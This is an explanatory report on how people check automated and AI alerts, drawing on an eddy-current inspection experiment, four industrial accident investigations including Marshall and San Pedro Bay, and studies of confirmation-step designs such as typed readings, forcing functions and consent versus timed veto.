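### Checking software's list of flaws in a weld

Inspectors use non-destructive testing to look for flaws in a part without damaging it. One method, eddy-current testing, induces small electric currents in metal and detects where a flaw disturbs them. An inspector then searches the resulting image for "indications", signals that may come from a flaw. Software can list the indications with their positions and sizes, but the inspector has to check the list and sign the report.

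In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) examined this check after a risk assessment for inspecting containers of spent nuclear fuel. Experts in that assessment had rated eddy-current testing as less vulnerable to human failure than other methods, partly because they trusted its software. She wanted to know what would happen when the software was wrong.

Bertović's final sample was 68 trainees in non-destructive testing, who knew the field but had never evaluated such data. After half an hour of training, they checked reports on seven images of a weld with 36 real indications. The reports supposedly came from the software, but she had written them herself, so the aid was again scripted rather than a learned model. She planted seven errors in the reports: three missing indications, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

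On average, the trainees accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. They overlooked an average of 1.75 of the three missing indications and about half of each of the other kinds of error. Bertović had told half of them that the software was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct", but this made no measurable difference. The two phrases are fairly similar, and the first error came within the first ten indications, so the trainees could form their own opinion of the software.

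In screen recordings of 44 trainees, only 57% zoomed in on every indication and only 39% measured every one, although the written procedure required both. Those who overlooked two or three of the missing indications zoomed in much less often than those who overlooked one or none. Incomplete checks were therefore common, as in the earliest AutoCAMS study, and looking without paying attention may have played a smaller part. The recordings can't show that zooming in more would have prevented the errors, since a careful person may both zoom in more and notice more.

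Trainees who spotted their first error early also accepted fewer errors overall (2.9, compared with 4.1 for the others). This difference resembles the benefit of an early failure that Manzey and colleagues found, but it may be partly an artefact, because anyone who overlooks the first few errors has already accepted several by the time they spot one.

About 71% of the trainees also changed the size of at least one indication that the software had measured correctly. Their check reduced the number of missing indications from three to about two, but increased the number of wrong sizes from two to almost five. Whether this made the reports better depends on how serious a missed flaw is compared with a wrongly measured one.

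Bertović calls these changes disuse of the aid, but suspects that some trainees misunderstood the task. Trainees who honestly tried to measure again could also have got a worse value because they were beginners, so a changed result is weak evidence that they distrusted the aid.

Like the Siemens experiment, this one had no group working without the aid. Bertović left that group out because an earlier medical study had already made the comparison. In that 2004 study, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues asked experienced film readers to examine 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. When the software left a cancer unmarked or marked the wrong place, readers using it found significantly fewer of these cancers than readers without it. This is better evidence that an aid can cause trained people to make omission errors, though the task was a hospital one.

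Machine learning is now also used in non-destructive testing. For example, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) apply it to ultrasonic inspection of carbon-fibre aircraft parts in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*. Bertović's results are a reason to measure how inspectors check such systems, but her error rates may not apply to certified inspectors or to models whose failures are less obvious.

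### When the answer comes weeks later

Suppose that on 1 March an AI alert predicts that a pump bearing will fail within 30 days. If the technician dismisses the alert, he will know by the end of the month whether it was right. If he replaces the bearing on 3 March, the predicted failure can no longer happen. He can examine the old bearing, but even visible wear doesn't prove that it would have failed in March.

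A maintenance technician who wrongly dismisses an AI alert learns of the mistake when the machine breaks down, and people remember it. If he replaces a part unnecessarily, the work looks like good maintenance, so he is less likely to learn that the alert was false.

A maintenance technician who gets two alerts a month learns slowly how reliable they are. After a year he will have 24 results, assuming he finds out whether each alert was correct. If 12 were, the alerts' true predictive value could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. An inspector who judges 24 boards in two minutes gets much more practice but not necessarily more feedback, because a defect she lets through may turn up months later at a customer's site.

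Operators can get feedback on an alert by deliberately waiting to act on it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical operator who ignores an alert to replace a pump because she wants to see whether the prediction comes true. She has a spare pump ready, so a failure would have minor consequences. Given the costs in Section 2, this can be a sensible choice, and what she learns will help her with later alerts. But she can't learn much from a single trial, because if the software gave the pump a 70% chance of failing, a pump that keeps running doesn't show that the software was wrong.

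A log of overrides is also hard to interpret, because this operator's rejection would look the same in it as one from a colleague who had stopped reading the alerts.

### What maintenance staff report

The results on inspectors above all come from measured decisions, but the evidence about maintenance staff does not. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a predictive-maintenance project in one division of a company, based on company documents and interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner.

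The software issued a warning whenever certain values crossed a threshold. The warnings burdened the operators, who also had to start and stop the plant, prepare production runs, keep parts supplied and do basic repairs. The warnings could also undermine trust in the system. Operators coped by pooling them and deciding which needed immediate action. They often worked out the causes with technical specialists, and what they found led to changes in the system. Managers discussed whether only selected key users should be allowed to adapt the warnings.

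This is a plausible account of how people handle more alerts than they can check, and pooling them is probably better than checking whichever arrives first. But the interviews can't show whether the operators chose the right warnings, because a warning they put off could have been a false alert or a correct one they wrongly dismissed.

Interviews are also a poor way to detect inattention. In the circuit-board experiment, the students who worked after the robot overlooked more defects but rated their own effort and performance about as highly as the other students. Maintenance staff could just as sincerely describe their checks as careful when those checks miss a lot.

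A limited search found no published field study that counts how often maintenance staff accepted wrong AI alerts or overrode correct ones, though such figures may exist, particularly inside companies. Software can easily log overrides, but to judge whether each decision was right, a plant would also have to record the part's condition, both when technicians replaced it and when they left it running.

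## What do accident investigations show about trusting and dismissing alerts?

Plants rarely publish how their staff handle alerts, but after a serious accident, investigators reconstruct what the operators saw and decided, often to the minute. The four accidents below involved operators on the job using conventional alarm or leak-detection systems, not machine learning. The harm did not come from acting on a false alarm in any of them.

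| Accident | What the system showed | Type of failure | Time until operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield, 2005 | A tank level that had stopped rising | Reliance on a faulty instrument | About 3 hours |
| Marshall, 2010 | Repeated leak alarms | Wrongful dismissal | About 17 hours |
| San Pedro Bay, 2021 | Eight leak alarms | Wrongful dismissal | About 16 hours |
| Toledo, 2022 | 3,712 alarms | Alarm flood | At most 23 minutes |

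The times are measured from when the gauge stuck at Buncefield, the rupture occurred at Marshall, the first leak alarm sounded at San Pedro Bay, and liquid entered the wrong vessel at Toledo.

### Buncefield: a gauge that stopped moving

At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the control-room screen at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, stopped showing the petrol level rising in Tank 912, although the tank was still filling. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers saw it and told the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, and the cloud exploded almost at once, injuring more than 40 people. The regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, published their account, *Buncefield*, after the criminal trial had ended.

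The tank had three high-level alarms, but none could sound because they all took their level from the stuck gauge. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol got too high, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractors who installed the switch left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

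The supervisors had little to check the gauge against. If petrol flowed in at 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank took in about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between the gauge sticking and the overflow. Anyone who knew that flow could have worked out that an unchanging reading had to be wrong. But other people controlled this pipeline, the supervisors had no direct reading of its flow, and nobody told them when it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Their only screen could fully show just one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

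The supervisors relied on the alarms, in Meyer's sense, to know when a tank was nearly full, but they did not fully trust the equipment. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and one supervisor had asked for a back-up switch. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge themselves without logging the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it failed.

The COMAH Competent Authority put most of the blame on management. It criticised the fault logging, the maintenance, the lack of detail in the written procedures for filling tanks, and the workload, which sometimes reached 84 hours in seven days with overtime.

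An automatic cross-check might have caught the stuck gauge. According to the regulators, later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when a tank's level didn't match the filling data. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says a similar function was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The two accounts disagree about whether the depot had such a check, but by either account it wasn't in use.

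### Marshall: a leak alarm with a ready explanation

Enbridge ran Line 6B, an oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during the last minute of a planned shutdown, corrosion and fatigue cracks broke the pipe open in a wetland at Marshall. Three alarms appeared almost at once, for an invalid pressure, a low suction pressure and the shutdown of the Marshall pump station. By 6:03 the operator had received at least eight more, including a severe leak alarm from software that compared measured flows with those predicted by a hydraulic model of the line. These times come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

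Enbridge's procedures called for emergency notifications after three signs of a leak. Instead, the shift lead consulted an analyst, whose job was to interpret the leak software. By 6:05 the analyst had blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour in a partly filled pipe. The leak alarm then cleared by itself, as it always did once the oil stopped flowing, but the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

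The next shift started the line at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared within eight minutes. Enbridge required a shutdown if staff couldn't resolve a suspected column separation within 10 minutes, a limit it had adopted after a 1991 spill in which its controllers had also mistaken a rupture for column separation. The shift lead instead followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and pumping continued for 59 minutes. The operator was sending about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, while the terminal at the far end had received 71,062 gallons since the start. He told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

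The analyst then told the shift lead that the alarm was "false", and the supervisor on call advised another restart. It ran from 7:20 to 7:52, setting off more leak alarms and producing almost no pressure. At 10:16 a shift lead on the third shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the evening before, but the dispatchers never contacted the pipeline company. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called to report oil getting into the creek. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons released.

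Column separation was a poor diagnosis even on the evidence available in the control room. It usually occurs around high ground, and the land near Marshall is fairly flat. Line 6B had produced only three alarms of this kind in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. More importantly, a rupture also leaves a void in the pipe, so the software would indicate column separation in either case. The pressure graph in Section 3 had the same weakness.

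Pumping the line could tell the two apart, because the shift lead had estimated that about 20 minutes of it would fill the void. After nearly an hour the line still had no pressure, which a vapour pocket could hardly explain. The staff had this result by 5:03 a.m. but took it as a sign of severe column separation.

The NTSB concluded that inadequate training had let the rupture go undetected for so long. Few staff had ever dealt with a real rupture, they had not trained as teams, and they had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit. The supervisor deferred to the analyst, who was not in charge. The procedures also did not require staff to rule out a leak before considering other explanations.

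### San Pedro Bay: eight alarms in one night

On 1 October 2021, controllers on an oil platform off California received a leak alarm at 4:10 p.m. for a pipeline that ships' anchors had damaged months before. NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) records seven more alarms between 5:52 that evening and 5:28 the next morning. The controllers stopped and restarted the line seven times. They shut it down for good at 6:04 a.m. and learned of the spill from a boat crew at 8:09.

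The operators had a plausible reason to doubt the first alarm. A fault on the platform had just raised the water content of the pipeline from the usual 0.5% to about 50%, and they assumed this had triggered a false alarm. Alarms for lost communication with the shore were also common, with six in one two-hour period that day. The day controller, who had slept for about two and a half hours after an 18-hour shift, told investigators that he took the leak alarm for another communication fault because "it happens to us all the time".

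The software also wrongly placed the leak at mile 0, the platform itself, so a worker inspected the pumps, meters and pipe there and found nothing. The oil was escaping from the seabed, less than five miles from the shore. The software estimated locations from two pressure meters about 17 miles apart, and according to the company's spill plan, it was reasonably accurate only for leaks larger than 20% of the flow.

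These controllers checked extensively, unlike the students who skipped readings. They let the line settle, switched flow meters and had the leak software rebooted. Each time they restarted pumping, a new alarm came within 10 to 17 minutes. A leak could explain this, but so could software that misreads the line whenever a pump starts. From about 12:20 to 2:20 a.m., they compared by hand the amount of oil leaving the platform with the amount reaching the shore, and found 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing.

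That result was close to real verification because it bypassed the leak software, though it still depended on the flow meters. The controllers sensibly stopped the pump and sent out a boat, but the crew had to search in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights. At 5:10 the crew reported finding nothing, and the controller restarted the line one minute later.

Failing to find oil is weak evidence against a leak if the search would probably have missed it. Suppose the missing barrels made a leak 80% likely, and the boat had a 50% chance of spotting a slick at night. After an unsuccessful search, a leak would still be 67% likely. These figures are invented, but the same boat did find the oil within an hour of starting a daylight search.

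Better evidence was available on shore. A ship's crew saw a sheen at 6:13 p.m. and reported it to the Coast Guard at 6:30, and a satellite image from 6:58 showed a possible slick. The national centre that receives such reports was not required to tell the pipeline company and didn't. At both Marshall and San Pedro Bay, outsiders had noticed the spill within about four hours, while control room staff were reassured by the lack of news or by a search that found nothing.

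The company's procedure required controllers, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the system indicated one, so they should have done this checking with the line out of service. Based on the recorded stops and starts, the pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours after the first alarm. The NTSB attributed the controllers' response mainly to insufficient training. They had never trained on a simulator or received formal instruction in the leak-detection system. The NTSB also named the water, the wrong location and the frequent communication alarms as contributing factors.

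### Toledo: more alarms than anyone could read

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than operators can respond to them. Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had been in an alarm flood for nearly 12 hours before the fire there on 20 September 2022. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* reports 3,712 alarms in total. AIHA (2024), an American association of occupational health specialists, reports a peak of 281 alarms in 10 minutes, about one every two seconds, and says people can respond to at most 10 in that time.

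The average was about 52 alarms in 10 minutes, so even five operators sharing them equally would have been over that limit for the whole period. At the four minutes per check assumed in Section 2, checking every alarm would have taken about 247 hours of work, which the operators could not have done however vigilant they were.

The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion* traces the trouble to the day before, when water built up in a vessel in a crude-oil unit and liquid overflowed into other equipment. At about 6:09 p.m. on the day of the fire, naphtha, a flammable liquid, began to fill a drum that normally held only gas. It then flowed into boilers and furnaces, several of which gave off thick smoke, according to CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023). *BP's Toledo refinery hit by multiple problems, leak before fire,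 agency finds* (Shivaprasad, Patel and Verma, 2023) reports that workers drained naphtha onto the ground from about 6:32 and that the vapour ignited at about 6:46. The two workers who had released the naphtha died.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the alarm flood contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow. But the workers who drained the drum evidently knew that it contained liquid, and AIHA notes that they lacked a procedure for removing it. Draining the drum, the final step, was therefore a dangerous response to a problem they had recognised, and neither trust nor distrust of an alarm explains it. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists the alarm flood as one of four safety issues, alongside overflow prevention, the management of abnormal situations and learning from incidents.

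The refinery's operating company has since revised its alarm rules. According to the CSB, it now measures alarm floods daily and monthly and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. The company is thus treating alarm floods as a property of the plant, which seems right.

There is little evidence that AI helps operators sort through a flood of alarms, though this is an obvious use for it. The formaldehyde-plant experiment described in Section 4 included simulated floods. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, found that participants with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did, including the group with AI support. But these ratings are weak evidence of how well participants handled the alarms.

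### Where automation bias fits

To catch the problem at Buncefield, even an operator with no automation bias would have had to open a hidden window on the screen, remember an earlier level and guess the flow. At Toledo, she could not have read the alarms. At both sites, the equipment, workload and procedures explain far more than any habit of trusting automation, although waiting for alarms at Buncefield was an omission error in the strict sense.

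On the two pipelines, the operator would have had a real chance of responding correctly, so judgement mattered more there. The evidence was on her screen or a calculation away, and a written rule required her to shut down. Yet at Marshall the error continued through two changes of shift, and two analysts, several operators and their managers accepted it. When so many people reach the same wrong conclusion, one person's inattention can't be the main reason. Shared training and habits are more likely.

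The staff at Marshall rejected what the software reported and trusted a colleague's explanation of the alarm over the pressure reading, so this was not automation bias in the usual direction either. If a diagnostic aid had given the same explanation, "column separation", the case would look much like the wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance, which the NTSB quotes, calls automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause a "desirable" feature of leak-detection systems. But a program that relied on the same misleading sign of vapour could have made the analyst's mistake, and operators might have found its diagnosis even harder to dispute.

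At San Pedro Bay, the controllers disbelieved the leak alarm but trusted the location that came with it. They searched there, found nothing, and took this as evidence that there was no leak. Their trust in the location led them to wrongly dismiss the alarm, and it is the clearest sign of automation bias in the four accidents. Each piece of information in an alert can be wrong separately, so an operator can trust the alert too much and too little at the same time.

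### What accident reports leave out

Because readers of an accident report already know about the rupture, the Marshall operator seems to have made a discovery that everyone ignored when he wondered aloud whether he had a leak. At the time, a leak was one of two possible explanations, and the other had usually been the right one. Hindsight also weakens the controllers' own explanations, which they gave to investigators after learning that the alarms were correct.

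The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Agencies investigate disasters, and neither a correctly dismissed alarm nor, usually, a commission error causes one. Stopping a pipeline because of a false alarm, for example, may disrupt a day's deliveries but is unlikely to prompt a federal investigation. So although none of these four cases involves a commission error, that doesn't mean such errors are rare in control rooms. The NTSB has grouped Marshall and San Pedro Bay with another accident in which doubts about the control system's data also delayed a pipeline shutdown, which shows that the pattern recurs but not how often.

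Calculating how often operators mishandle alerts requires knowing how many they handled well. Part of that information is available for Marshall. Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If only one of those calls concerned a real rupture, the predictive value was below 0.1%. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz says 99 in 100 leak alarms are false, but this is his opinion rather than a count.

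With so many false alarms, the staff's expectation was understandable, but it didn't justify skipping a decisive check. Cleaning up the Marshall spill cost about $767 million, and if costs rose in proportion to the oil, the restarts accounted for about $620 million of it. Even if only one alarm in 1,000 signalled such a rupture, a check that reliably exposed it would be worth up to $620,000 per alarm. Sending someone to walk along the pipe would have cost far less. This calculation involves some hindsight because it uses the bill for an exceptionally expensive spill, but the check would be worthwhile even for a much cheaper leak.

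The causes that investigators name are also judgements. Nobody can rerun the night at San Pedro Bay with well-trained controllers or a correct leak location, so the reports can't show how much either would have helped. They are more reliable on the sequence of events than on the relative importance of the causes.

### What carries over to machine learning

The alarms at Buncefield were set to go off at fixed levels, and the leak software at Marshall compared measurements with a physical model. The San Pedro Bay system calculated a volume balance and then applied a pattern-recognition test, which does not necessarily involve learning from data. How often operators dismissed these systems' alarms is therefore weak evidence of how often they would dismiss AI alerts.

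Some of these mechanisms also apply to AI alerts, because they don't depend on how the software reaches its result. A learned model would have received the same flat reading from Tank 912's gauge. It might have flagged the reading as abnormal, but only if someone had set it up to do so for that tank, and the depot already had trouble with that kind of setup. An AI alert can also disappear for the wrong reason, as the Marshall alarm did when the flow stopped, so a score that falls back below its threshold doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

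Unusual operating conditions are probably a bigger problem for learned models than for Enbridge's software. Enbridge's staff knew that their software was unreliable during column separation and could explain the physical reason. Engineers may not know in advance which conditions will mislead a model trained mostly on steady operation. Startups, shutdowns and process upsets seem the most likely, and in two of these accidents staff attributed a correct alert to such a condition. A warning that the model is outside its usual range would be accurate at these times, but it would also give operators an easy reason to dismiss an alert about a real leak.

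An investigation of an accident in which an operator accepted or dismissed an AI alert would be much better evidence. Investigators would need the model's version, inputs and score from the time of the alert. If the plant has since retrained the model and kept none of these, nobody can establish what the operator saw.

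## Which designs of the confirmation step reduce the error?

Enbridge's procedures did not require staff to rule out a leak before they accepted another explanation for an alarm. A confirmation step can require this by blocking the action until the operator completes a specific task. It is hard to design a task that makes operators use the evidence instead of clicking past it. Few researchers have tested such requirements in process control with incorrect advice, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation, ship navigation and online experiments.

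### A confirm button and a warning

The simplest design is a button that the operator must press before the software acts. Across the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 58 engineering students used the AutoCAMS action aid, which had such a button, without having seen the aid fail, and 14 of them (24%) confirmed its first wrong diagnosis. Pressing the button takes about a second. This step lets an operator stop a mistake she has already noticed, but it doesn't help her notice one.

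The researchers had also warned these students to check every diagnosis. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) put such warnings to a harsher test in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. The prescribing software raised alerts about dangerous medicines, and the researchers had decided in advance which alerts would be false. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should "always double check" with a built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert.

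Students left out a safe medicine in 64% of cases when the software raised a false alert about it, compared with 7% when they had no alerts. The warning and the link clearly didn't solve the problem. They may have helped a little, but every group had them, so there was no comparison group to test this.

The 64% figure may not apply to a refinery. Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and leaving a medicine out can feel like the cautious choice, as starting a standby pump can. But a general warning would fail in either place, because people hear it long before the alert that matters and don't learn from it what to check.

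A reminder on every alert would at least appear when the operator is deciding whether to confirm it, but neither the AutoCAMS experiments nor the prescribing study tested one. An operator who sees the same sentence fifty times a shift will presumably stop reading it, so a reminder that names a particular instrument reading to check seems more promising than "please verify".

The prescribing software had another feature that many plants might copy. Students could accept an alert by removing the medicine, but had to give a reason to override it. Requiring a reason guards against overriding correct alerts, which students did in only 8% of cases, but it also makes accepting a false alert the easier choice. Lyell and colleagues didn't test a version that asked for no reason, so we don't know how many of the wrong acceptances the requirement caused. Where acting on a false alert would do as much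 harm as missing a fault, it makes little sense to require a reason only for overrides.

### Why compulsory clicks may not be enough

A stricter design locks the confirm button until the operator has opened every reading she needs. This would prevent incomplete checks, at least as measured by missing readings in the log. The first AutoCAMS experiment suggests how much this might help.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis there, 11 had opened everything. Even if all 24 students who caught the error had also opened everything, 11 of the 35 who made a complete check (31%) still followed the aid. If a locked button had made the other seven open everything, and they had erred at the same rate, about two of them would still have followed the wrong diagnosis, and the total would have fallen from 18 to about 13.

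That estimate is probably too favourable. The 35 students opened the readings because they wanted to check, or at least because the researchers had asked them to. Someone who opens a reading just to unlock a button has no reason to read it, so looking without seeing could become more common. Compulsory clicks would also make the log useless for spotting warning signs, because every acceptance would look like a complete check.

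### Asking for the reading that matters

An operator who must type in a reading has to keep the number in mind long enough to copy it. Typing the value would have made it harder for the three AutoCAMS students to mistake a low nitrogen flow for a normal one, but an operator who expects 100 could still type 100 when the reading is lower.

Which reading the software asks for matters more than how many. A useful one has different values under the proposed fault and its nearest rival. Bayes' rule shows how much it can change the picture:

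odds on the AI's diagnosis after the reading = odds before × (chance of this reading if the diagnosis is right / chance of this reading if the rival is right)

Suppose an AI aid diagnoses a defective pressure sensor, and such diagnoses are right nine times in ten. If the only other possible fault is a blocked valve, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the aid's diagnosis. A falling pressure reading is equally likely under both faults, so checking it doesn't change the odds. A low nitrogen flow, however, has a 2% chance of appearing if only the sensor is defective and a 95% chance if the valve is blocked. Seeing it lowers the odds to about 0.19 to 1, which means the aid's diagnosis is only 16% likely to be right. The operator therefore learns more from one reading that distinguishes between the faults than from ten that are equally likely under both, which only take up time.

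An operator who has to type in a reading could enter 40 correctly and still confirm the AI's diagnosis of a defective sensor without comparing the two. The software should therefore also require the operator to select the fault that the reading fits. This wouldn't stop someone who knowingly overrules the reading.

If the control system already has the flow reading, software can compare it with the diagnosis faster and more reliably than a person can. Engineers should then build that comparison into the software rather than make an operator retype the reading. Typed entry makes more sense for evidence the computer lacks, such as the reading on a pipe gauge that a colleague has to go and check. It is then useful even if the operator is inattentive, because someone must visit the gauge to get the reading.

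None of the experiments in this field described so far tested a confirmation step that requires operators to enter a reading. This step would probably add about ten seconds when the reading is on the screen and several minutes when it isn't.

### The operator's judgement before the AI's

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision and make people think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, the idea comes from medicine and aviation. Examples there include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis becomes final, and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

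The best-known experiment with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online study in which people chose ingredients for meals. In one design, they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI significantly more than adding an explanation to its recommendation did.

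The researchers found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. The designs also helped some people much more than others. Those who benefited most scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A plant can't assume that everyone on a shift enjoys it, especially at night.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too much friction can increase mental load and make people perform worse. Operators who dislike a confirmation screen may find a way around it, because they will see it again within the hour and can't simply quit as they could with an online form about meals.

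People who give an answer before seeing a system's advice can still abandon it. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Kate Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners chose a drug for a patient and then saw the software's advice. When the advice was wrong, some doctors switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their first answers did show which errors came from the advice, and logging operators' first diagnoses could reveal the same kind of error in a plant.

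For process control, the AutoCAMS figures allow a rough calculation of what the design could achieve. Students working by hand diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to the operator's. In 1,000 faults:

| Operator's first answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 865 | about 45 |
| Wrong | about 85 | about 5 |

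The operator and the AI would disagree about 130 times, and both would be wrong only about five times. Each disagreement would give the operator a reason to check further, so in principle she could catch 45 of the AI's 50 errors. But the AI would be right in about two thirds of the disagreements. She would need a reading that shows which answer is right, because she would catch none of the AI's errors if she always accepted its answer and would gain nothing from the AI if she always kept her own.

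In practice, the operator's errors and the aid's are probably related, because a drifting sensor or an unusual fault can mislead both. Having the operator look for the cause first also takes up most of the time that the aid saves. A ten-second delay would matter little in most plants when the operator has ten minutes to respond, but it would be too long for an inspector who has five seconds per board.

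Predictive alerts raise another problem, because an operator whose readings are all within their limits has no reason to make a diagnosis until the software alerts her. The software could warn that cooling flow may fail within ten minutes but withhold the suspected cause until she has entered her own. However, if the early signs are too faint for a person to see, she will answer "nothing wrong", and having committed to that answer, she may be more inclined to dismiss a correct alert.

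### Easier access to the readings

Easy access to raw data is the design best supported by studies of simulated process control, but mainly as a way to keep people from wrongly dismissing alarms. When students in the container experiments could see an image of the container's contents, they almost stopped ignoring alarms that were usually false. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment by Bustamante, in which access to such data helped people tell true alarms from false ones when only 18% were true.

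Easy access to information did less to make people check alarms that were usually true. The medical students could open the drug reference with one click, yet they followed most of the false alerts. Easy access helps operators who already want to check, but operators have little reason to check when the alerts have been right for weeks.

In the container experiments, making the check longer reduced checking of green lights more clearly than checking of alarms. Engineers who move the trends two menus deeper may therefore see little change in how operators respond to alerts, while operators stop checking equipment that has raised none.

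*Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, 2002) reports better information sampling and decisions with an integrated display in a simulated spacecraft. In a plant, such a display would show the alert beside the two or three trends that distinguish the likely faults, with the trends on the same time scale. This adds no work for the operator, probably saves her time, and avoids hidden windows like the one at Buncefield.

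A designer must also decide how much advice to put beside the readings. In a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice on either the wing or the tail. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behaviour contradicted the aid. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid recommended an action.

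The AutoCAMS groups showed no such difference, but they were too small to rule one out. Pilots in icing conditions also have less time than most control-room operators. Still, holding back the recommended action until the operator has settled on a cause has little downside, and it keeps her from judging the diagnosis by how harmless the repair looks.

### Consent or veto?

A confirmation step can require the operator's consent before the software acts, or it can use a timed veto, where the software acts after a fixed delay unless the operator stops it. One experiment suggests that a veto may leave operators better informed than consent does, even though it sounds more dangerous.

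Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the AutoCAMS life-support task in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*. Their aid was an expert system, which uses a model written by engineers and does not learn from data. At the lowest level of automation, it only guided operators through a search for the fault. At the medium level, it gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. At the highest level, it carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it.

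In a tenth of the trials, the aid failed completely and participants had to find the fault alone. Fault-finding slowed more among people used to the medium level of automation than among those used to the highest, although the researchers had expected the highest level to leave people least prepared. A possible explanation comes from the record of which readings people opened: those at the highest level used their free time to examine the fault while the software handled the repairs.

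Manzey and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the veto result, because the veto came with a fixed waiting time and practice also had strong effects. An operator can't shorten a fixed wait by agreeing quickly, so she loses no time by checking, whereas if the aid needs her consent to act, every second she spends checking delays the repair. The AutoCAMS students who had to confirm before the aid acted did spend less time checking than those whose aid only named the fault.

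The waiting time, rather than the veto, may therefore have encouraged people to check. Researchers could test this by giving a consent group the same wait, with the confirm button inactive until it ends. They would also need to make the advice wrong rather than remove it, because an operator whose aid disappears knows that she has to find the fault herself.

Whatever its effect on attention, the choice between consent and veto decides what happens when nobody responds in time. For an alert that the operator doesn't get to:

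expected cost under consent = predictive value × cost of a missed fault

expected cost under a veto = (1 − predictive value) × cost of a false action

Using the illustrative figures from Section 2 (a predictive value of 28%, a missed fault that costs $100,000 and a false action that costs $2,000), an unanswered alert costs $28,000 on average under consent and $1,440 under a veto. The software should therefore start the standby pump unless the operator vetoes it. If the action is an emergency shutdown and a false one costs $1 million, the average cost under a veto rises to $720,000 and consent is clearly better. These estimates leave out independent protection, which might limit the damage from a missed fault and strengthen the case for consent.

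Under a timed veto, an alarm starts an action unless the operator objects in time, so an operator who is too overloaded to respond approves everything by default. At the peak of the Toledo alarm flood, operators would have had about two seconds to object to each action.

### Confidence figures and graded alarms

If each alert came with a reliable estimate of the chance that it is correct, operators could spend their time on the doubtful ones. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts marked "90%" are correct. A model's score of 0.83 isn't necessarily an 83% chance of a fault, and a calibrated estimate can become inaccurate when the feedstock changes. Even with perfect calibration, about one in ten alerts marked "90%" is false, and the estimate doesn't show which.

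Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence figures with a simplified ship-steering task. An aid advised participants which way to turn to avoid another ship and gave the wrong direction in four of the 32 cases where they needed to turn. In the second experiment, half the participants also saw how confident the aid was, but this brought no benefit. Participants followed the aid less on harder problems, regardless of whether it might still have been more accurate than they were.

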